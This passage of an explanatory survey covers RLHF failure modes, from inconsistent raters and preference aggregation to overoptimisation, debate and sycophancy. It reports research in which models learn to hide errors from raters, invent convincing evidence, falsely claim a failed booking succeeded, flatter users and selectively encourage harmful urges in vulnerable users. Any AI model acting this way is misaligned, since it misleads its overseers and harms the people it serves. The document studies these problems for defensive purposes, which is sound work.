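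Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than rater error. The categories make this plausible but don't prove it, because a rater who chose the short answer about necklaces might choose the long one tomorrow. Only asking the same person again would reveal this.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 cases in an existing dataset, PRISM, in which the same person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the same exchange, "Hello" and a friendly greeting in reply, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In a second dataset, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, 17% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave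 a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems the maximum rating of 100 and a rephrased version 0.

The researchers examined 44 cases from PRISM in which one person had given clearly different scores to identical exchanges. They attribute 25 of them to what survey researchers call non-attitudes, answers people give when they have no opinion but have to respond. In another 14, people seem to have formed an opinion on the spot, depending on what they happened to notice. For instance, a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model can seem balanced or evasive, and one person scored it 87 one time and 54 another. This classification rests on the researchers' own reading of a small number of cases.

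Inconsistent raters also erred in a particular direction. In the harm ratings, the less consistent half of the raters scored requests an average of 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Averaging over more raters of the same kind would therefore not have removed the error. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of the requests.

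It is less clear whether the remaining raters are better. A rater who scores every request 100 is perfectly consistent, so consistency may partly reflect a habit of giving extreme scores. Removing inconsistent raters could also exclude people with more permissive views. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering a reward model's data this way would improve it.

Even perfectly consistent raters may interpret a question differently from one another. One might take "helpful" to mean informative, and another comforting. Asking each rater the same question again won't reveal this. In such cases, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend rewriting the instructions before trying to reconcile the answers.

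### Why averaging does not settle lasting disagreement

Suppose the owner, her husband and their daughter each have a firm opinion about what the robot should do first in the evening:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | dishes | laundry | vacuuming |
| Husband | laundry | vacuuming | dishes |
| Daughter | vacuuming | dishes | laundry |

Suppose that, of three people, two prefer dishes to laundry, two prefer laundry to vacuuming, and two prefer vacuuming to dishes. Each person is consistent, but the majority preference is circular, which is known as a Condorcet cycle. A reward model gives each chore a single score, and no set of scores can reproduce that circle. If it trains on an equal number of comparisons of each pair, the best it can do is give all three chores the same score. It then predicts a 50% chance that either chore in a pair is preferred,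 when the majority's choice is actually preferred 67% of the time. Asking 300 people with the same mix of opinions would not change this.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent a group's preferences only if they contain no such cycle. It also shows, under assumptions it calls mild, that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of possible responses grows. This may matter less in practice, because a cycle among mediocre responses does little harm if everyone agrees on the best one.

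Averaging can also overrule a majority when there is no cycle. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), the standard way of fitting a reward model ranks options in the same order as the Borda count, a voting method that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another. Suppose three people in a household of five want their cups put in the dishwasher first, the sink second and on the table last. The other two prefer the sink, then the table, then the dishwasher. The dishwasher gets 6 points, the sink 7 and the table 2, so the robot learns to use the sink, although most of the household prefers the dishwasher. The result depends on which options the robot happened to try, because if nobody had compared the table with anything, the dishwasher would have won by three votes to two.

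An average also hides disagreement between raters. If two people press green for a mug on the shelf and two press red, the average is zero, the same as for a place nobody cares about. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even if the training data included every rater's vote. A language model trained on such rewards would learn to satisfy one side and ignore the other.

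One proposed remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. When given two pairs of answers, only one of which raters disagreed about, the new model's probability of identifying the disputed pair was 0.16 higher than that of standard reward models. An agent that can detect disputed answers can ask the user what they want, but it still can't identify which person wants what.

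### Separate models for people and groups

Cobot had a separate model for each user. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) give three reasons in *Cobot in LambdaMOO*: people had different preferences, the agent could learn faster if it didn't have to discover how the presence of each of some 250 users mattered, and a few enthusiasts would have dominated a shared model. User M's 594 responses would have counted as much as those of about 30 users who each responded 20 times.

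When several users were in the room, Cobot picked its action from a mixture of their policies. Suppose User M is there with one other person, whose preferences Cobot hasn't learned. If both policies count equally, the probability of a roll call is the average of User M's 0.99 and the other person's 0.22, or about 0.61. User M still has a strong influence, but can't increase it further by pressing the button more often.

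Cobot learned well from the few users who put effort into training it. Its policies for Users M and S closely matched the pattern of their rewards, and it learned that some people's preferences depended on the situation. User P, for example, followed Cobot to its usually empty home room to train it there, and seemed to want different behaviour than in the Living Room. But for the vast majority of users, the learned policy was close to random. Isbell and colleagues think these people gave too little feedback and may not have had strong preferences.

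Training a separate model for each person handles disagreement but requires more labels. If a robot needs 1,000 labels to learn one person's wishes, a family of four has to supply 4,000, unless the robot can reuse what their wishes have in common. Random errors multiply all of these numbers. Personal models also assume that each person's preferences are stable, and may learn passing moods if they aren't. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore advise developers to check for stability before they personalise.

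A model for each group of similar people needs fewer labels per person than a model for each person. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes recent work on language models that takes this approach or personalises the reward, some of it called MaxMin-RLHF. A max-min objective aims to make the worst-off group as satisfied as possible. Suppose one policy satisfies 70% of users at a level of 0.9 and the rest at 0.1, while another satisfies everyone at 0.6. The first has the higher average, 0.66, but the second is better under the max-min objective. *Hidden Consensus* warns that even these methods can discard acceptable alternatives if they train the model towards a single answer.

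Choosing between the average and the worst-off group is a judgement about fairness, which the designer has to make before training on the rewards. Cobot could please its users in turn because a roll call annoys people for only a minute. A household robot can't take turns if the owner wants the balcony door open for the cat and her husband wants it closed because of the toddler. The couple could reward the robot for good compromises, but they may disagree about those too.

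## Work that looks better to the rater than it is

Even if the couple settle all their differences and never press the wrong button, they can only reward the robot based on what they see and what they believe about the rest. If the robot breaks a cup and leaves the pieces on the floor, the owner presses red. If it happens to push the pieces under the sofa, she sees a clean floor and presses green. These presses alone are enough to teach the robot to push the pieces under the sofa, even if it has no wish to deceive her and no idea what she believes.

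Even without tricks like this, training makes the rater's judgement a worse guide. Suppose the robot makes 100 mistakes a week and the owner notices 90 of them. Her punishments gradually eliminate those 90, leaving the ten she doesn't notice. The robot has improved greatly, but it now looks perfect to her, so her rewards can't remove the remaining mistakes. If hiding a mistake takes less effort than avoiding it, the number of hidden mistakes can also grow.

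OpenAI saw an agent do something similar in 2017, while testing training from comparisons between clips. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to judge. This was an easy case because they could tell that the hand was empty and knew what the evaluators needed to see. It is much harder to know what extra information evaluators would need to judge a tax return.

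### Raters who see only part of what happens

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model the problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the agent sees everything, but the rater sees only part of it, such as a log file. She forms a belief about what happened and tends to prefer whichever of two recordings has the higher expected return under that belief.

When a rater sees only part of what happened, the return she expects can differ from the true return. Lang and colleagues show that a standard reward model with unlimited comparisons learns the return she expects, apart from a constant, if the same events always look the same to her. The agent then maximises how good its work looks to her. More comparisons don't help, because they only make the reward model match her mistaken expectations more closely.

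Two quantities describe her mistakes:

overestimation error = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation error = max(0, G − G_obs)

An agent shows *deceptive inflation* if its work looks better to the rater than the truly best policy's and she overestimates it more on average. It shows *overjustification* if its work is truly worse than the best policy's but she underestimates it less. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who has one hour a week with an adviser and spends all of it on the details of last week's work. The adviser is very well informed, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next. Lang and colleagues prove that the policy that looks best to the rater must show at least one of these faults if it is not truly the best and the truly best policy does not look best.

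In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. Success is worth 10 and failure −5. If the agent installs CUDA normally, a failure leaves an error message in the log, but the agent can also choose to suppress error messages. A hidden failure is worth −6 because the rater dislikes hidden errors.

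If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the agent may have stopped after the drivers, for a total of 1, or hidden a failure, for a total of 1 − 6 = −5. A rater who thinks both are equally likely values such a log at −2. The table shows this case and another in which the rater is more suspicious and the chance of success is much lower.

| Policy | True value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Apparent value | True value (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Apparent value |
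|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA normally | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA with errors suppressed | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

The first case is an example of deceptive inflation. The normal installation is best, but training selects the one with suppressed errors because it appears to be worth 4.5. If the rater's suspicion were above 5/6, training would no longer favor hiding errors.

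In the second case, suspicion creates the opposite problem, called overjustification. CUDA will probably fail to install, so the agent should stop after the drivers. But the rater is so suspicious that a log without CUDA looks terrible to her, so the agent attempts the installation anyway to show that it isn't hiding anything.

Lang and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model for the rater's beliefs. In four small tests, the standard version never found the best policy. The corrected version found it three times, though they put one of these successes down to luck. It failed in the first case in the table, where a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The rater's choices therefore reveal only the average value of the two, and a reward model can fit those choices perfectly and still give a huge reward for success with suppressed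 errors.

These tests used a simulated rater whose beliefs the researchers knew exactly. The designer of a household robot would have to know what its owner assumes about everything she doesn't see.

### Raters who see everything but miss the errors

A rater can also have all the relevant information but too little time or skill to use it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how training the model affects the judgements of real people in this position.

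The study used two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage available. In the second, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

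The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model. One used a reward model based on people's judgements of answers and arguments for this task. The other used a general reward model based on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This imitated people in a pilot study, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

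| | Questions, task-specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong judgements, before → after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the models' answers more often after training, although the answers were hardly more accurate. With the task-specific reward model, people judged the answers less accurately than a coin toss would. Adding raters who make the same errors would only make the wrong verdict more certain.

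Training made the models' wrong answers harder to spot. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which was easy to notice. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it made up was more convincing. In one case it invented statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing.

The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that passed all three to five tests an evaluator had written, even though it had never seen those tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the dataset's tests for its problem, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests.

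Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, so they weren't making less effort. Reinforcement learning itself didn't cause the problem, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

This is strong evidence that the effect can occur without anyone intending it, but weak evidence of how common it is in today's models, because the experiments used small models with 7 billion parameters and people could only judge an answer right or wrong. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers got the highest rating, but in a test set called Marketplace the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

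### Pushing a reward model too far

If a reward model replaces the rater, the agent can exploit the model's errors in predicting the rater's judgements, as well as errors in the judgements themselves. New human judgements can reduce the model's errors, because a person will reject nonsense that the model scores highly, but they don't reduce the rater's own errors.

Overoptimisation occurs when an agent pushes a measured reward so far that the quality it was meant to represent falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this for the first gap, using language models of the GPT-3 generation. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human rater. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices and then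 used them to guide a language model.

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the model from its starting point by the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the score from the simulated rater followed

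R = d(a − b·d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. For reinforcement learning, the formula was R = d(a − b·log d). Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25. Choosing the best of 150 answers gives d = 2 and a gain of 1. Choosing the best of 22,000 gives d = 3 and a gain of only 0.75, even though the chosen answer has a higher predicted reward. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

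Random errors alone would not explain the decline. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score 4 points above the mean are then, on average, only 2 points better than the mean. The score overstates the improvement by a factor of two, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. If quality falls as the score rises, the reward model's errors must follow some other pattern, such as becoming larger for unusual answers.

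Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimise more than one with 1.2 billion. The KL penalty used to train InstructGPT had much the same effect as stopping training earlier, and did not improve answers at the same distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues caution that this last result may depend on their settings.

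*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that don't train a separate reward model. It fitted the reinforcement learning formula to these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that in a simplified model the gain can grow no faster than about

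√min(log M, K)

This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that the gain at first rises with the square root of the KL divergence. It also implies that a designer should let the agent move further from its starting point only as log M grows. In tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain closely followed the square root of log M. A straight line in M fitted much worse, but log M without the root fitted almost as well in some tests.

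If the rule held exactly, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion (1,000⁴). At one minute each, that is about eight million years of full-time work, so raters can't realistically remove overoptimisation just by judging more pairs. But the theory assumes that the pairs are chosen without any information about which answers are better, so choosing them more selectively might help. The tests again used a reward model as the judge, and the researchers only chose or reweighted existing answers; they didn't train a language model on the rewards.

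### More time, better tools and AI critiques

Giving raters more time helps them judge misleading answers better. In Wen and colleagues' question-answering task, the correct answers come from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. But if five people spend 20 minutes each on a question instead of one person spending three minutes, each judgement takes about 33 times as much human time.

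Removing the time limit may not be enough either. The task-specific reward model was trained on judgements from people who had no time limit and were told to do their best, yet it produced the largest rise in wrong judgements. These people may have missed the errors too, or the reward model may have learned to predict their judgements imperfectly.

Better tools can help raters find more faults in the time they have. *ExCritique* (2026) describes an interactive display for finding faults in AI-written explanations. In a controlled study, people found more faulty explanations with it than with a simpler tool, even in a short, timed task. The study used existing explanations, so it didn't test whether people would still find the faults after a model had trained on their verdicts, which is the situation in which Wen and colleagues' evaluators struggled.

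An AI system can also point out possible faults, but then the rater has to judge its criticisms as well. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's verdicts on teaching videos. The researchers had planted errors among the verdicts, and the experts caught 44% of them but also objected to 10% of the correct verdicts. At these rates, if 20 of 100 verdicts were wrong, the experts would catch about nine errors, miss eleven and wrongly object to eight correct verdicts. Some experts changed their own ratings after seeing a planted error, and 17% of these changes were misdirected.

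AI critiques can also make raters agree for the wrong reason. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper using the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the conference's own reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The narrower range may mean the critique anchored their ratings, though four people are too few to be sure. If it did, a designer who treats agreement as a sign of reliability would trust these ratings more than the original ones, even if the critique was wrong.

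### Judging the steps as well as the result

Another remedy is to have the rater look at how the agent got its result. In the CUDA example, she could read the agent's commands instead of the log, see the one that suppresses errors, and punish it even when the installation succeeds. In Lang and colleagues' model, enough comparisons by a rater who sees everything are sufficient to identify the best policy. A rater who judged the robot's steps would also have caught it pushing the broken cup under the sofa.

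However, Wen and colleagues' evaluators could read every line of the program and every sentence of the argument, and they still accepted many wrong answers. If they had rewarded each sentence separately, they might well have rewarded an invented statistic. Wen and colleagues suggest that more detailed feedback might be harder to exploit, but leave this for future research.

Rewarding steps also encourages the agent to make them look good. A robot might carry each cup with exaggerated care while its owner watches, which would be overjustification if it slowed the work. A language model's steps are often text. If that text doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, rewarding it improves the text without necessarily improving the answer.

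### Debate between models

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides which is right. Researchers hope each system will point out errors in the other's argument that the judge would otherwise miss.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the general topic. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words.

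Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser, which argued for one assigned answer while the judge asked questions, made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The researchers regard this single-adviser setup as a simulation of the supervision in ordinary RLHF. A weighted combination of several judges' votes worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

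These gains are encouraging, but the resulting rewards would still be poor. Even if all mistakes were independent, a judge who is right 57.6% of the time would need to give about 43 times as many labels as a perfect judge, and a group that is right 65.3% of the time about 11 times as many. The debaters also weren't trained on the verdicts, so they had no chance to learn which false arguments these judges tend to believe.

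AI judges would be cheaper, but debate helped them less reliably. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses debate directly to label rewards. A judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument before giving its verdict.

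Carro and colleagues describe two other projects from 2026 that trained models through debate. Wells and colleagues used a weaker AI model as the judge and improved accuracy on mathematics problems, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward exploitation than standard training with an AI rater. These results suggest that debate can reduce exploitation without eliminating it.

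The advantage may also shrink as agents improve. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compared oversight in four games, including debate. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in ability, but success in all four games fell as the supervised system became stronger. The 2025 experiments also assumed that both debaters would argue against each other. Carro and colleagues told their debaters to stick to their assigned positions, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have agreed.

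## Flattering and influencing the rater

Suppose the household robot brings its owner a cup of tea just before she inspects the laundry. She sees every crease, but the tea has put her in a better mood than usual, so she presses green. Or suppose she believes that repotted plants need their roots trimmed. The robot has learned that trimmed plants tend to die, but it trims the roots anyway because that earns a green press. The robot hides nothing in either case. These two rewards depend on the owner's mood and opinions, so a better view of the work, which would have exposed the broken cup under the sofa, would not change them.

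Researchers call such behaviour sycophancy, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) describe in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. A robot that agrees with its owner when she is right is not being sycophantic, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count only inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment that calls for correction or qualification.

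### How training enlarges a small preference

Even a slight preference for flattery among raters can lead training to produce a lot of it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* from the two steps of RLHF: learning a reward from raters' choices, then training the model on that reward.

Suppose a language model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time before reward training. Raters who compare an agreeing answer with a correction slightly prefer the agreeing one, choosing it 55% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward for agreeing is then higher by log(0.55/0.45) = 0.2. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.2/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The trained model agrees 65% of the time at β = 0.1 and 93% of the time at β = 0.05.

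If raters lean towards the correction by the same margin, training at β = 0.05 reduces agreement from 20% to less than 1%. But agreement can rise further from 20% than it can fall, so if raters lean towards agreement on 35% of such questions and towards correction on the rest, the overall rate still rises to about 33%.

The effect also depends on the starting model. If it agrees with the false belief only 0.1% of the time, the same lean at β = 0.1 raises this to just 0.7%. The strength of raters' preferences also matters, so counting which answer wins more often can be misleading. Suppose agreement wins 55% of the time against nine corrections out of ten, but only 5% of the time against the tenth, which is exceptionally good. The average reward difference is then slightly negative, so mild training would make the model agree less.

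Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. For each question containing a mistake, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. When a program chose the highest-scoring of several answers, giving it more answers to choose from increased agreement on these questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. However, the language model was told whether to endorse or correct each mistake, so the 30–40% figure doesn't show how often a trained model flatters real users.

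They also conjecture that raters who judge answers to their own questions favour agreement more than independent raters do, because they may believe the mistake in the question. Nobody has confirmed this. If true, it would be a problem for training by human reward alone, where the owner typically both makes the requests and gives the rewards.

### What the ratings show

Sharma and colleagues tested five now-obsolete assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. The assistants also praised an argument more if the user said they liked it.

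To find out whether human ratings were responsible, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive they were. They then fitted a model to predict people's choices from these features. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

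The reward model used to train Claude 2 was itself trained partly on these choices. In a test with 266 common misconceptions, it scored a flattering answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the flattering answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer scored higher 45% of the time. The researchers had picked each flattering answer from 4,096 attempts, so these answers were unusually persuasive. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training on text probably contributed to it.

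Bhattacharjee and colleagues challenge the idea that raters generally want agreement. They used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers were in three collections of human judgements. In HH-RLHF, the collection that Sharma and colleagues had analysed, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries. In all three collections, the most common result was that both answers were graded equally agreeable.

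Much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user stated a correct fact. But when the user made an invalid claim about morality or a personal relationship, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The gap seems to depend heavily on who the raters are and what instructions they get.

These results are evidence against a universal preference for flattery, but they don't contradict Shapira and colleagues, whose argument holds even if raters favor agreeable answers on only some questions. Excluding ties, HH-RLHF raters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, compared with 55% in the example. Many of those choices were right, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a model might still learn from them that agreement is rewarded in general.

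### What flattery does to the people who reward it

Some flattery doesn't involve a factual claim. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong", a model might reply that they did what was right for them. This contradicts the user but still tells them what they hoped to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, call this social sycophancy. They tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they are to blame. The community had blamed the poster in every case, but on average the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

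In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. Half the models were set to flatter, about as much as commercial models do. Afterwards, people who had talked to a flattering model rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the quality of the answers 9% higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

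The version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues published in *Science* (2026) adds a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants, and reports that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The experiments measured what people intended to do, so the effect on their relationships is unknown. The ratings are more worrying for training, because if these participants had been giving the rewards, they would have reinforced the model that made them less likely to apologise.

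### Thumbs and hearts as rewards

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. According to OpenAI's own *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company published no results from training with each change removed in turn, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings reward.

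Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive response. The user trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage. It was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because a model that has learned to win approval will do well on a test that measures approval.

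The release started on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let behaviour or personality problems block a release, even if user trials looked good. It also promised to take expert testers more seriously and to let volunteers try some models earlier. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

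That account also promised more personalisation, which could make the problem worse. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it generally did so.

Meta published figures for a similar trade-off. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chatbot partly on the heart emoji that users can attach to its messages. They chose hearts because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. A reward model learned to predict whether a message would get a heart, and the researchers combined its score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions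 of the chatbot, with at least a million real prompts each:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users gave hearts to about one message in a thousand, so a 28% increase means 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The largest increases were in role play, relationship support and casual companionship.

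The goodbyes appeared because people often use a heart to close a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in every message while the user was still writing. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Saying goodbye exploits a habit of the raters rather than flattering them. The model also became more cheerful, which is harder to classify because some users may have wanted a friendlier chatbot.

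### Targeting the users who reward it

A model with some information about its users can learn to flatter only those who reward flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been safety-trained. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations, and the researchers repeatedly trained Llama to imitate well-rated conversations and avoid badly rated ones.

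The experiments used four settings. In one, users asked for political opinions, and the model learned to agree with even the most extreme views. In another, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. In a third, the model had to book tickets with a tool that failed. Users gave bad ratings if it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, a fault the rater can't see. It also learned to ask users whether they were sure they wanted to travel in such weather.

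The fourth setting resembled therapy. Users described urges towards drug use, theft or violence, and some gave good ratings if the model encouraged those urges. When every user rated this way, the model learned to encourage them all. The researchers then reduced the share of such users to 2% and gave them background descriptions that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

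Suppose encouragement earns +1 from 2% of users and −1 from the rest. A model that can't tell users apart averages −0.96 if it encourages everyone, so it learns not to. But if it can recognise the 2%, it can encourage only them and earn +1 from each without being penalised by the rest. Making such users rarer therefore offers little protection, as long as the model still encounters enough of them to learn to recognise them.

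Selective manipulation is also hard to detect. When 2% of users in training were open to manipulation, the trained model did no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which don't include the users it had learned to target. When asked to reason in writing before answering, a model trained with 10% of users open to manipulation almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

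These users were programs, and the researchers had designed some of them to reward bad advice. The study therefore shows what training is likely to produce if some real people reward bad advice, but not how many would. Paid raters are harder to target because a model usually has no information about who will judge its answer. A household robot trained by its owner could target its rater more easily, since it can observe the same person for years.

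### When the agent changes what its rater wants

An agent can also get more reward by changing the rater's tastes, though these may drift on their own too. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, participants were more certain that they had been right after eight rounds with a flattering model. People who feel this certain might well rate an assistant lower if it later suggested an apology.

If an agent is supposed to satisfy someone's preferences but can also shape them, its goal becomes ambiguous. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes this by adding a variable θ to the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning. This variable represents the rater's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward for the same event can depend on θ, and the agent's actions can change θ as well as the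 outside world.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially hates the idea of being shown them, so the first theory earns −100. It also turns him into a believer, who values each further theory at +100. If the system then does nothing, he returns to his original views, under which doing nothing is worth 0.

If Bob gives each reward according to his preferences at that moment, showing him a conspiracy theory at all ten steps earns −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. The original Bob would value the same ten steps at −1,000, and Bob as he is at the end would value them at +1,000. All three totals measure how well the system satisfied Bob's preferences.

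If the process continues indefinitely and the agent discounts later rewards by γ, influencing Bob pays when

−100 + 100γ/(1 − γ) > 0

which is true for any γ above 0.5. The discount factors of 0.7 to 0.9 in early work with human trainers would all be high enough. An agent that considers only the next reward would leave Bob alone, but this isn't a general solution. Clickbait, for example, pays immediately and costs the user's trust later, so a short-sighted agent would use it and a far-sighted one might not.

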